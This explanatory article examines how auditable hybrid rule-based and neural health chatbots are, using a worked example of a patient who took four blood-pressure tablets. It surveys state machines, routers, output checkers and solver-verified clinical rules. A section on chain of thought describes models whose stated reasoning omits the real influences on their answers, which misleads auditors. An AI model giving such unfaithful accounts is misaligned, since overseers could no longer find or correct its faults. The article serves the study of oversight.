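# Hybrid rule-based and neural dialogue systems for health care: auditability, certification and oversight

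## What an auditor needs from a health dialogue system

A health dialogue system is a computer program that converses with patients, usually in writing, about symptoms, medicines or mood. There are three kinds. In a rule-based system, written rules or scripts fix the replies and the order of the questions in advance. In an end-to-end model, a language model (a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue it) produces the reply directly from the conversation, with no separate rules to decide what it may say. A hybrid system uses a language model to interpret the patient's words or to phrase the answer, while explicit rules control some of the decisions. When a reply harms a patient, or nearly does, somebody has to find out why the system gave it and whether it will do so again. The three kinds differ a good deal in how far they make this possible, which is a separate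 matter from how often their replies are right.

Rule-based dialogue systems came before neural ones. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by taking the user's sentence apart and reassembling the pieces as a reply. Scripted therapy apps such as Woebot, Wysa and Tess followed decades later. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that developers of these apps could manage most of the technical risk by writing the content carefully, because a script leaves little room for surprises. Careful scripting is no longer enough to do this when a language model generates the replies. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* recounts that the Woebot app closed in 2025 and that Wysa now runs generative AI inside a deterministic framework.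 OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that US users could connect their medical records to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

### A message about four tablets

Suppose a patient writes that they took four blood-pressure tablets after missing three days and now feel dizzy. The patient probably took the three missed doses along with today's, but has not said so or named the drug.

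Poison-centre staff handle telephone calls like this, and their guidelines show what a safe reply depends on. *Calcium Channel Blocker Ingestion* (Olson, Erdman and colleagues, 2005) sets out the American guideline for one common family of blood-pressure drugs. Most of the facts below come from its list. The first and last matter because advice differs from drug to drug.

- Which drug the patient took.
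- The strength of each tablet, and whether it releases the drug at once or slowly.
- When the patient took the tablets, and whether all together.
- Why: to catch up, by mistake, or to cause self-harm.
- What symptoms the patient has now.
- Whether the patient has heart disease or another serious condition.
- What other medicines or substances the patient has taken.
- How long the patient had gone without the drug.

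The message gives only the number of tablets, the length of the gap and one symptom. Some of the missing information could change the answer. For instance, stated or suspected self-harm requires immediate referral to an emergency department, whatever the amount taken.

Either dose or symptoms can be a reason to consider referral. For amlodipine, a drug in this family, the guideline gives 10 mg as the largest usual single dose for an adult and 30 mg as the lowest dose with reported toxicity. Staff should consider referral when a patient exceeds the first or reaches the second, whichever is lower, which for amlodipine means any dose above 10 mg. Four 2.5 mg tablets total 10 mg and stay within that limit, while four 5 mg tablets total 20 mg and exceed it. The patient's dizziness is a reason to consider referral at either dose, because the panel advised considering it for any patient with symptoms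 that the drug might reasonably explain, and named dizziness as an example. A system that checked only the dose would miss this. The panel was also writing for trained specialists, whose judgement could override any recommendation. A program that applies the same thresholds has no specialist to override it unless its designers provide one.

The name of the drug matters even within one family. The NHS's *Amlodipine*, a page of patient advice from Britain's public health service, tells patients to skip a missed dose and warns that an extra dose can be dangerous. The NHS's *Felodipine*, about a closely related drug, tells patients to take a missed dose when they remember it, unless the next is nearly due, and says an extra dose is unlikely to cause problems. Both pages direct anyone who has taken more than the prescribed dose to NHS 111, the urgent-advice service. After a break of several days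 from doxazosin, a blood-pressure drug of a different type, the prescriber has to work out the dosing again, so the three missed days may matter as much as the four tablets.

### The parts of a dialogue system

Engineers traditionally divide the work of answering such a message into four parts. The division grew out of programs that ask questions to fill in a form. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces that design to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system.

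The first part interprets the message by working out what the user wants and extracting the relevant values. For example, it turns a request for morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday into an origin, a destination, a day and a time. From the patient's message, it should extract a count of four, a gap of three days and a symptom. This step is called fact extraction here when its output feeds explicit rules. It turns free text into typed facts, such as "self-harm mentioned: yes, no or undetermined".

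The second part tracks the state of the conversation, which is everything the system has gathered so far. In the notation of *ESAinsTOD* (2026), a paper on training models for task-oriented dialogue, Bₜ = DST(Cₜ, Bₜ₋₁), where Bₜ is the state after turn t, Cₜ is the conversation up to that point, and Bₜ₋₁ is the state one turn earlier. If the patient's second message is only "amlodipine, 5 mg", the state must still hold the four tablets from the first message, and it will also hold any mistake made there.

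The third part, the dialogue policy, chooses the next action. Early commercial systems had a very simple policy. They asked questions until every blank was full, then looked up the answer and reported it. This suits flight bookings, but with the dizzy patient, the system would ask about tablet strength when it should already be directing the patient to urgent help. Jurafsky and Martin also describe policies that depend on how confident the system is that it has understood. The system rejects the input when its confidence is lowest, asks the user to confirm when it is somewhat higher, repeats its understanding in passing when it is higher still, and carries on when it is highest.

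The fourth part words the reply. It may fill in a template, or a neural network may compose a sentence from the chosen action.

| Part | Rule-based system | End-to-end model | Hybrid system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the message | Menus or keyword patterns, sometimes a trained classifier | Neural | Usually neural |
| Tracking the state | Rules that update stored fields | Neural, from the text of the conversation | Stored fields for the facts that the rules need |
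| Choosing the action | Rules | Neural | Rules for some decisions, neural for the rest |
| Wording the reply | Scripts and templates | Neural | Neural, often with fixed text for dangerous cases |

In practice, the columns are less distinct than they look. Even a rule-based system may use machine learning to interpret what people type. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes how Woebot matched patterns in the user's language to select a therapist-approved response. People had still written every reply it could give. In an end-to-end model, one network does all four jobs, so an engineer cannot inspect a separate component for each.

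The rule layer of a hybrid system applies explicit rules to a set of facts and returns a decision. One of the systems that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed uses rules for suicide and self-harm. When it detects such a topic, it bypasses ChatGPT and returns a prepared response with crisis lines. Designers differ over which decisions to give to rules, but in every case the rules act on what the interpreter gives them, so the old weakness of modular systems remains. Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, call it cascading error, in which a failure in one module passes down to the next. For example, if the interpreter records a patient's four tablets as one, even a perfect overdose rule will not help.

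### Four abilities that make a system auditable

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it more operationally for autonomous agents, as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify decisions during and after a run. Reconstruction covers decisions already made, but a health service that intends to keep the system running also has to know what the system will do next and how to repair it. An auditor therefore needs to be able to do four things, any of which a system may allow without the others: reproduce a decision, attribute it to a cause, predict behaviour on new input, and correct a fault without causing others.

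Reproducing a decision means getting the same result from the same input. A rule layer gives the same decision whenever the facts and the version of the rules are the same. A hybrid system can therefore keep a rule record of the stored facts, the rules that fired and the resulting decision, and anyone with that record and the rules can recompute the decision. Language models normally choose their words partly by chance, so repeating a reply requires the exact model, the full input and the settings, including those that govern the random choices. A saved transcript shows what the model wrote but isn't enough to run the decision again. Recomputing a decision from the rule record also doesn't show whether the stored facts were correct. If fact extraction wrote "self-harm: no" for a patient who had left the matter open, the recomputed decision will match the original and be wrong for the same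 reason. Checking the extraction requires the patient's own words as well.

Attribution means finding which part of the system produced the decision. In the example, the interpreter may have missed the dizziness, the rules may have had no entry for symptoms, or the component that words the reply may have softened "seek help now" into a suggestion. Each fault has a different remedy and perhaps a different person responsible. Reproducing a reply is not enough to identify its cause, since an engineer could freeze every setting of an end-to-end model, get the same bad reply a hundred times and still not know what in the message or the training led to it.

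Attribution also depends on what the designers chose to record. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat an audit as establishing what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Their policy check returns comply, violate or undecidable, and they prove that it always returns undecidable if a field the policy requires is absent from every relevant step of the record. For example, suppose a policy sends cases of suspected self-harm straight to an emergency department. If the record has no field for intent, a program cannot check compliance with that policy, however many other events the log contains.

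An auditor needs to predict how the system will respond to future patients. If a rule gives urgent advice for any symptom after an extra dose, the auditor can predict the rule layer's decision for every drug and every number of tablets, provided that no other rule overrides it and the extracted facts are correct. With an end-to-end model, the auditor has to test many messages and generalise from the results. This can yield a useful error rate, but it does not establish how the model will respond when the next patient writes "woozy" and misspells the drug. The same uncertainty applies to a hybrid system when it converts "woozy" into a fact for the rules to use.

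The fourth ability is correction. For immediate-release products, Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that a patient without symptoms after eight hours is unlikely to develop any, but they use six hours in their formal recommendations. Suppose a developer copied one figure and the clinical lead wanted the other. In a rule layer, the developer changes one number, reruns the stored cases and lists every decision that changed. To change an end-to-end model, developers rewrite its instructions or train it further. Either step can alter unrelated replies, so they have to test far more widely. Rules can also interfere with one another, especially in a large set, but the developer can at least see which decisions changed.

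Auditability is separate from accuracy. An end-to-end model might give safe advice more often than a rule-based system and still be harder to audit. A rule-based system that told dizzy patients to wait until morning would be dangerous, even though it would be easy to audit.

Auditability also differs from openness towards the patient. It is worth telling patients that they are talking to software and plainly explaining its limits, but an auditor cannot recompute anything from such a notice. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes its workings understandable to people. They hold that both contribute to an audit, but that auditors can assess a system that is neither transparent nor explainable in itself if the documentation, logs and access exist.

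### Chain of thought and faithfulness

A plausible explanation is easier to mistake for auditability, because modern language models produce one on request. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before or with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 and 12 cm. The model writes out Pythagoras' theorem, gets 13 cm for the third side, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Some models write out their steps because the user asks for them, others because training has rewarded it. Doing so often improves the answer and gives a reader something to check. For the patient with the tablets, a model might write reasoning that a clinician would accept: four tablets exceed the usual dose, dizziness could mean low blood pressure, and the patient therefore needs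 urgent advice.

Those sentences are faithful to the degree that they reflect what actually produced the advice. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithfulness. The steps must be causally relevant, so a step fails if it can be reversed without changing the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, which rules out a justification written for an answer the model had already reached. The account must be complete, disclosing every critical influence but not necessarily every internal computation. The reasoning must also be sound, meaning that it meets proper standards such as logic, but they hold this condition more loosely because a faithful account of bad reasoning would show its flaws. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) holds that information should travel from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and that reasoning is unfaithful when information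 bypasses the chain of thought. The model in the example might have reacted only to the words "four tablets" and mentioned dizziness because such explanations usually do. The text would read the same, and the auditor would wrongly expect the model to take dizziness into account next time.

In experiments, models have left decisive influences out of their stated reasoning, yet many researchers treat that reasoning as reliable. Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and judged that 217 supported their central claims by treating it as evidence of how the model reached its answers. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. This 40% share is a rough figure, because the sample is small and GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, but it is nearly twice the rate for the whole sample. In health care, a wrong account of a decision can leave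 the fault uncorrected when the next patient is treated.

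## Choosing which decisions the rules control

An auditor can recompute a decision from an explicit rule only if that rule made the decision, so a builder has to decide early what the rules will control. The rules can run the whole conversation, choose between a prepared answer and a generated one, check a finished reply before the patient sees it, or only list the information the system must collect. Researchers have built systems of all four kinds, some outside health care. Each kind would respond differently to the patient with the four tablets and the dizziness.

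### Rules run the conversation

In the strictest arrangement, rules set the questions, their order and the possible conclusions, while the language model turns the patient's words into values. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a somewhat looser system that refers patients to specialists on a national telehealth platform. A finite-state machine manages the dialogue, which means that the conversation is always in exactly one of six states and moves to another only when stated conditions hold. The states are greeting, collecting information, proposing diagnoses and a specialist, moderation of unsafe topics, emergency, and free dialogue. The language model still writes questions and proposes diagnoses, so the rules control the stage of the conversation more than its content.

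Each transition is a triple (q, c, q′), where q is the current state, c a set of conditions and q′ the next state. It fires when every condition in c holds for the input, which is the new message together with the earlier chat. If no transition fires, the machine goes to a default state.

The message about the tablets would take CLARITY from greeting to collecting information. An emergency detector reads the whole chat, and if its score passes a threshold, CLARITY enters the emergency state and follows a prepared protocol. If the score stays below the threshold, the model asks further questions until another classifier estimates that the system has collected enough information. The model then proposes diagnoses and matching specialists, so the dizzy patient might get a referral to a cardiologist instead of urgent advice.

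The rules restrict what can happen in each state, so CLARITY, for instance, cannot propose a diagnosis before the readiness condition holds. But because learned classifiers supply the conditions, the rules cannot guarantee that the machine enters the right state. On 682 chats, each labelled by three physicians, the emergency detector caught 49% of the real emergencies (its recall), and 72% of its alerts were correct (its precision). About 7% of dialogues on the platform are critical, so in 1,000 dialogues the detector would catch about 34 of 70 emergencies, miss 36 and raise about 13 false alarms. The clinical stakeholders chose the detector's threshold because every alert goes to an on-call physician and may send out an ambulance. A questionnaire about danger signs, which every user sees, is meant to catch the missed cases, but Shaposhnikov and colleagues do not report how many it catches.

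Their definition also doesn't specify which transition takes priority when the conditions for two are met at once. If the dizzy patient meets both the emergency and readiness conditions, someone needs to have specified in advance that the emergency comes first.

In a pilot of 55,856 dialogues, 54.7% ended in proposed diagnoses and a referral. In a smaller pilot, consultations averaged 2 minutes 13 seconds, and 31% of users felt the system had asked too few questions. The component that asks the questions averaged five seconds to respond. The team did not track what happened to patients afterwards.

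### How a correct process reaches a wrong conclusion

*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that controls the content more tightly. It takes citizens through Danish Covid-19 guidance using a process graph, which defines what must or must not happen and leaves everything else open. The nodes are activities, such as answering a question. A link between two activities can mean that one must come before the other, makes the other required, or changes whether the other applies. An engine records whether each activity has happened, whether it is still required and whether it currently applies. The conversation reaches a conclusion only when no activity is still required.

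A graph for the tablets could require four questions as soon as the patient reports an extra dose: which drug it was, what strength it was, why the patient took it and what symptoms they have. When the patient answers in free text, the interpreter receives the current question, the other open questions and the permitted values for each. It returns a value for the current question and any values it can infer for the others. The program asks the patient to confirm each inferred value, such as "dizziness", before storing it.

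Suppose the engine asks whether the patient took the tablets to cause self-harm, and the patient writes, "Not really, I just wanted a rest from everything." The interpreter returns "no". The engine checks that "no" is a permitted value, marks the question as answered and moves on. It has skipped nothing, and the graph allows every step. But the patient receives the advice for an accidental extra dose, when the guideline calls for immediate referral on any suspicion of self-harm.

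Errors in the extracted facts can cascade into the decision. The rule engine guarantees only that the decision follows from the facts it receives, but the patient needs a decision based on the true facts. A type check shows that the rules can process the extracted facts, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

The prototype gives only partial protection here. It asks patients to confirm inferred values but not direct answers like the one above. It displays its reading under each answer with a button to change it, but a dizzy patient may not look. The interpreter also returns no confidence score, so the program cannot reject doubtful readings. A builder could ask for confirmation of the few facts that matter most and allow "undetermined" as a value, with a fail-closed policy that assumes the more dangerous value whenever a fact is undetermined. The policy would help only if the interpreter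 flagged the patient's answer as doubtful.

Chalkidis and colleagues have not yet evaluated the prototype. They find that graphs become hard to understand beyond 20 to 30 activities, which is a problem for a clinical lead who has to approve one.

Another way to reduce the damage is to give the model less to do. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a system that applies clinical guidelines to patient records. When a condition needs working out, the model extracts only the raw evidence and a program does the rest. For the tablets, the model would extract "four" and "5 mg", and the rules would multiply them and compare the result, 20 mg, with the limit of 10 mg.

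*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model can follow prepared questions. The system, TriageMD, picks one of 100 American Medical Association flowcharts, asks the yes-or-no questions in it and advances only when the model reads an answer as a definite yes or no. It handled 99.10% of 37,200 simulated answers acceptably, where asking the question again counted as acceptable. With vague answers, it moved straight to the correct next step 23% of the time and nearly always asked again otherwise. With short, clear answers, it took a wrong step 1.89% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong step over ten such questions would be about 17%.

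Choosing the flowchart was harder. TriageMD picked the right one for 84.66% of 2,000 simulated opening statements. A patient on the wrong chart can answer every question correctly and still get advice for a different complaint, since a chart for dizziness, for example, might never ask about tablets.

This arrangement is the least flexible, since patients can report only what the designers anticipated, but it need not feel stiff. In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three therapy chatbots for eight days, all using the same language model. Users rated the version with a 12-state machine 3.96 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.04 for a version with the same material in a single prompt and 3.21 for an unguided one. Differences in trust, empathy and satisfaction were not statistically significant. The state-machine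 version also had a long-term memory and exercises chosen to suit the user, so its structure may not fully explain the higher rating. A language model also judged when users had said enough to move on, which makes the conversation smoother but the transitions harder to audit.

### Rules choose who answers

Patients often arrive with separate questions and no wish to be interviewed. Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGenChat*, apply rules to each question as it comes. Their HIV chatbot can reply in two ways. A small language model can compose an answer, with the two most similar stored questions and answers as context. Alternatively, a rule-based system can return a verified answer from 47 question-and-answer pairs published by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, or decline to answer. The router works through four checks:

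1. It estimates risk from keywords. "Die" signals unacceptable risk and "medication" high risk, while most other questions count as limited risk. Any question that scores above 0.8 goes to the rule-based system.
2. Until the rule-based system has answered 15 questions, it answers everything.
3. After that, the router combines the model's confidence, its past agreement with verified answers, and the risk of the question and draft together. The draft goes forward only if the combined score exceeds 0.5.
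4. If a verified answer is available for comparison, the draft must also exceed a similarity of 0.6 to it. If none is available, the draft passes.

The patient's message contains neither "die" nor "medication". Unless someone has put "tablets" or "dizzy" on the list, the question counts as limited risk, and a model with high confidence and a good record may answer it. The fourth check offers no protection, because nobody has stored an answer about four tablets after a three-day gap. If "tablets" is on the list with a high enough score, the message goes to the rule-based system, which has no suitable answer either. The patient's safety then depends on what the designers wrote for refusals, and a refusal that doesn't direct the patient to urgent help would be a poor outcome.

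The router guarantees that the patient never sees a generated answer to a question that scores above the limit, but a dangerous question might not score that high. A similarity threshold could also treat contradictory instructions as interchangeable, because "Take the missed dose when you remember" and "Do not take the missed dose when you remember" have nearly the same wording. This would matter for amlodipine and felodipine, because the NHS advice for the two drugs differs on this point.

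Aydin and colleagues did not measure how often the router chose correctly, how long it took or how users fared. They ran Granite Guardian, IBM's model for detecting harmful content, on the 47 UNAIDS pairs. It flagged four, including the official answer about unprotected sex between two people living with HIV. All the material came from a trusted source, so the flags look like false alarms, and the test could not show how many harmful messages the detector would miss. In principle, only answers to risky questions lose flexibility, but those are often the questions where the patient's circumstances matter most and a stock answer fits worst.

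### The model writes and a separate layer checks

A builder can also let the model write freely and then inspect the result. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that does this for a German expert witness, who uses a locally run model to prepare reports on damaged medical devices. The system runs one check before the model writes and another after.

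The input check is a set of logical conditions. For example, if the input contains a safety-critical keyword, it must also give the type of failure and a risk category. The formula is ¬K ∨ (F ∧ C), which is true if there is no critical keyword or if both fields are present. A version for the patient could be ¬extra dose ∨ (drug ∧ strength ∧ reason). The patient's message reports an extra dose but gives none of the three required details, so the gate would block the model and the system would have to ask for them. This guarantees that no text appears while a required field is empty, but, as with the process engine, a completed field can still contain wrong information.

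After the model writes its text, a program checks it against the source material for unsupported claims and omitted facts. The program compares dates, numbers and identifiers exactly, allowing for differences in format, and scores free sentences on five measures of similarity. Suppose the patient has named amlodipine 5 mg, and the model writes, "Four 2.5 mg tablets are within the usual limit. Rest until you feel better." An exact comparison can catch the 2.5. The program must rely on similarity scores to catch the second sentence, which contains no number, and to detect that the reply never mentions dizziness.

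Sigloch and Benzmüller planted errors and omissions and ran each component 100 times. The input gate caught every missing requirement. The output check caught 83% of invented structured values, 76% of invented phrases and 72% of invented statements. It also caught 90% of missing values, 90% of missing phrases and 65% of missing statements. The program compares structured values exactly, but only after a text pattern finds them, so it can miss some invented ones. The results table has no column for false alarms, so a builder cannot tell from it how often the check would hold up a good reply.

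This check is also harder to apply to replies to patients. A damage report should contain only what the file supports, but a patient's message never contains the advice, good or bad, that a reply might give. The check would need to compare the reply with approved guidance or with rules about what a safe reply must contain. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) uses such rules, written by clinicians. Researchers also proposed safety middleware after the Tessa eating-disorder chatbot gave harmful advice.

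The input gate took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Checking statements took 16.6 seconds per report chapter on a powerful desktop computer. A chat reply is far shorter than a chapter, but the patient has to wait while the system writes the whole reply and then checks it. For comparison, the health assistant in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) answered in 2 seconds on average when it used only tools and 2.6 seconds when it also searched documents.

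The system also adds to people's review work. When one expert wrote three reports with it and three without, total working time was 30% lower with the system, but final review took twice as long. A chatbot has no expert waiting to review each flagged sentence, so its designers must decide in advance whether an alert blocks the reply, triggers a rewrite or sends a fixed text.

### Rules keep track of what is still unknown

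The loosest arrangement leaves the talking to the model and gives the rules a checklist. González and Díaz (2026), in *An Auditable Symbolic–RAG–Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration*, built GRACE for company websites and tested it on enquiries to an estate agent and a cleaning firm. A manager approves a list of goals, each with a question, a weight and a criterion for completion. The state is a row of zeros and ones, sₜ, with a one for each completed goal. After each message, the system updates goal i by

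sₜ₊₁,ᵢ = max(sₜ,ᵢ, zₜ,ᵢ),

where zₜ,ᵢ is 1 if the visitor has newly supplied what the criterion asks for. Only the visitor's own words count as evidence, so a price in the company's documents cannot complete the goal of learning the visitor's budget.

If the goals were drug, strength, reason and symptoms, the patient's message would give the state (0, 0, 0, 1). If the patient then asks, "Should I still take tonight's tablet?", a separate component answers from stored documents, whether or not the goals are complete, and GRACE adds at most one question, perhaps about the drug. The answering component receives only the current message, so even a patient who named amlodipine earlier could get the advice for felodipine. This is a minor nuisance for house-hunters, but a medical system would have to hold back some answers until certain goals were complete.

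The formula guarantees that a completed goal never becomes incomplete again, and this held in all 119 visitor turns of the 34 scripted conversations. The guarantee also makes false completions permanent, and because GRACE asks only about incomplete goals, it won't ask about a wrongly completed goal later. GRACE recorded the correct state after 84.9% of turns and at the end of 94.1% of conversations. In one error, a visitor asked for three bedrooms and a swimming pool, and the system marked the budget as known. Similarly, a health care system might mark the tablet strength as known when a patient mentions taking five medicines.

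A second rule limits how hard the system presses. GRACE asks about the unfinished goal with the greatest weight, but only if the question scores at least zero on

U = 0.4R − 0.2B − 0.2D − 0.2P,

where R is relevance, B burden, D repetition and P privacy sensitivity, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. Consider a question about self-harm that is fully relevant, burdensome and private. It scores 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so GRACE may ask it once. If the patient ignores it and the second attempt counts as moderately repetitive, the score falls to −0.1 and the system drops the question, whatever its weight. This is good manners in sales, but in health care some questions need an exemption.

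*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter checklist for medical interviews. A gate blocks diagnosis until the system has covered eight aspects of the symptom, such as onset, location and severity. In 150 simulated cases, the full system covered an average of 6.7 aspects, compared with 2.4 without the gate. The average was below eight because the interview stops after 15 turns and the case goes on to diagnosis even if the checklist is incomplete. The program also marks an aspect as covered when the model asks about it, before the patient replies, so asking "When did the dizziness start?" would complete "onset" even if the patient didn't know.

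The gate made interviews more complete, but with the gate alone, diagnostic accuracy fell from 38.0% to 32.7%. Accuracy rose to 49.3% when the system also generated five sets of diagnoses instead of one. Part of that gain may come from having more guesses, because the scoring accepted a correct diagnosis anywhere in the pooled sets.

González and Díaz's design adds one model call to each turn, on top of the search and the answer, but they did not measure the delay. The extra call lets patients say things in any order and ask their own questions. This makes the design the most flexible of the arrangements with a stored state, but also the one whose rules prevent the least.

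### Matching the arrangement to the task

The choice should depend mainly on the hazard, which can vary within a single system. For the tablets, a routing rule, which has to run first, could send any message reporting an extra dose and a symptom straight to fixed urgent advice. A process graph could then handle extra doses without symptoms, where the answer depends on drug, strength and reason. General questions about blood pressure could go to the model, with a check on its replies.

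The hazard also depends on who acts on the result. *Minimizing Chat-Bot Risks in Telemedical Applications* describes a partly rule-based system that collects symptoms for clinicians to analyse at an outpatient visit. If an answer is incomplete, the clinician only has to ask another question, provided that urgent symptoms are dealt with before the appointment.

| Arrangement | Hazard it suits | Openness of the conversation | Need for free wording | Fault to guard against |
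|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules run the conversation | High, where an agreed procedure exists | Narrow: one task with known questions | Low: fixed text for the advice | A value of the right type that is wrong |
| Rules choose who answers | Mixed: a few dangerous topics among many harmless ones | Medium: separate questions on a known subject | Medium: free for harmless topics only | A dangerous question in unexpected words |
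| The model writes and a separate layer checks | Moderate, or high if a person approves each reply | Wide | High | An unsafe sentence or omission that the check misses |
| Rules keep track of what is still unknown | Low, unless a gate also holds back advice | Wide, with a fixed list of things to learn | High | A goal marked complete too early |

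## Writing clinical rules and testing them on conversations

Much of what clinicians know about safe replies is judgement about particular cases, and two clinicians can judge the same case differently. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* describes turning such judgements into rules that a program can apply. Chenhan Lyu and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, built a rule layer that checks a mental-health chatbot's reply before a user would see it. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology on the research team settled its four safety checks. The team then compared the layer with a language-model judge, a language model that reads a reply and decides whether it meets a written rule. They ran everything on stored conversations, with no live users.

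### From judgements to rules

The team drafted the checks from published guidelines, and the clinicians corrected them while marking 94 user messages, 19 in a pilot and 75 afterwards. Each clinician separately recorded the type of problem, its severity and which checks mattered for the reply, and noted how they had decided. They also answered design questions, such as which crisis lines count and which check takes priority when several fire.

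Marking messages exposed gaps in the draft rules. One pilot message concerned self-injury without suicidal intent, and the draft did not specify whether this counted as harm to self. One clinician decided in writing that a reply in such a conversation must give a crisis line, but that disordered eating alone does not require one. Under the final rules, "I can't take it anymore" signals a crisis when it is about the person's life, but not when it is about a breakup. A reply that quotes a calorie target to argue against it still counts as giving a target, because both clinicians preferred the cautious reading.

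| Check | When it fires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1, crisis resources | Severity is crisis or the context is self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 (the US crisis line) nor 911 | Block the reply and give resources |
| C2, referral | Severity is moderate or higher, and the reply does not suggest a licensed professional | Keep the reply and add a referral line |
| C3, medication | The reply names a medicine and gives a dose or an instruction for taking it | Block the reply |
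| C4, non-reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour | Block the reply |

The checks use sixteen typed facts. Seven describe the message: the context, the level of distress, the level of impairment in daily life, and four yes-or-no crisis signals. These signals are an indication of crisis, an acute spike in distress, a mention of lethal means, and a question about medication quantities. The other nine facts describe the reply, such as whether it names a medicine or suggests seeing a professional. If any crisis signal is present, severity is rated as crisis. Otherwise, it is the higher of the distress and impairment levels.

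With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the first check becomes

C1 = (severity = crisis ∨ context = self-harm) ∧ ¬R,

where R is true if the reply contains 988 or 911.

These rules suit one kind of service, the mental-health chatbot, as the patient with the four blood-pressure tablets shows. The patient reports a quantity without asking about it, so fact extraction might return yes, no or undetermined for the medication-quantity question. If it returns yes, severity becomes crisis, and C1 blocks any reply that lacks 988 or 911, even one that gives a poison centre's number. If the reply also tells the patient to skip tomorrow's amlodipine, C3 fires too. The NHS page on amlodipine gives instructions of this kind, but a mental-health chatbot has good reason not to give them.

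### How far the clinicians agreed

Lyu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The clinicians agreed in 80 of 94 cases (85%) on whether C1 mattered for a message. Chance agreement would have been about 64%, so κ was 0.59. It was 0.50 for referral, 0.72 for non-reinforcement and 0.88 for medication, although the last figure depends on only five messages where the medication check mattered. The clinicians gave the same severity to 59 messages and differed by at most one level on 89.

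These are moderate figures for the two checks that decide most outcomes. The clinicians agreed on every dimension for only 41 messages. For 52 others, the more experienced clinician's label became the reference, under a rule both had accepted beforehand, and the last was settled in a meeting. The more experienced clinician, a trainee, also answered the four questions about the rules that came up during marking, so the rules depend heavily on one trainee's judgement. When the team rescored its results with the other clinician's labels, no comparison changed direction. That is reassuring about the results, but a health service would still want a larger panel, with members from outside the development team, before treating the rules as settled clinical opinion.

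### Checking the rules with a solver

An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. To prove that a rule set has some property, an engineer uses the solver to search for a case in which the property fails. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the property holds for every combination of facts.

Lyu and colleagues used the Z3 solver to prove seven theorems. Five concern severity. For example, severity is crisis exactly when a crisis signal is present, and combining two raised levels never produces a level higher than either. The other two show that C1 fires exactly in the cases described above and never fires for disordered eating below crisis severity. Most of these theorems restate a definition, so they were unlikely to fail when the team wrote the rules, but they become useful when somebody edits the rules.

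Suppose a later editor, wanting to be careful, adds disordered eating to the contexts that require a crisis line. This contradicts the clinician's written decision, and the editor may not know that the decision exists. The solver receives the revised C1 and looks for a case that satisfies

context = disordered eating ∧ severity < crisis ∧ C1.

No such conversation exists under the original rule, because C1 requires either a self-harm context, which the first condition excludes, or crisis severity, which the second excludes. Under the revised rule, the solver immediately finds a conversation about disordered eating with mild distress, no crisis signal and no crisis number in the reply. The editor can show this case to the clinicians, who can either restore the exception or change their minds.

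Rules can also contradict one another, so that no reply is acceptable. Suppose the service starts to answer questions about medicines and adds a fifth rule that when a patient reports an extra dose, the reply must name the medicine and explain what to do about the next dose. Let m mean that the reply names a medicine, i that it gives an instruction for taking it, and d that it states a dose. The new rule requires m ∧ i, but the medication check, C3, allows a reply only if ¬(m ∧ (d ∨ i)), which is false whenever m and i are both true. The solver therefore reports that no reply can satisfy both rules. Without this test, the developers might learn of the conflict only when the system blocked every reply to patients who reported an extra dose.

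The four original rules cannot conflict in this way. A reply that gives 988, suggests a professional and contains nothing about medicines, targets or the behaviour itself passes all four checks whatever the message. A chatbot that sent this reply to everybody would pass every check, so the rules set only a minimum for safety, and a builder has to measure usefulness separately.

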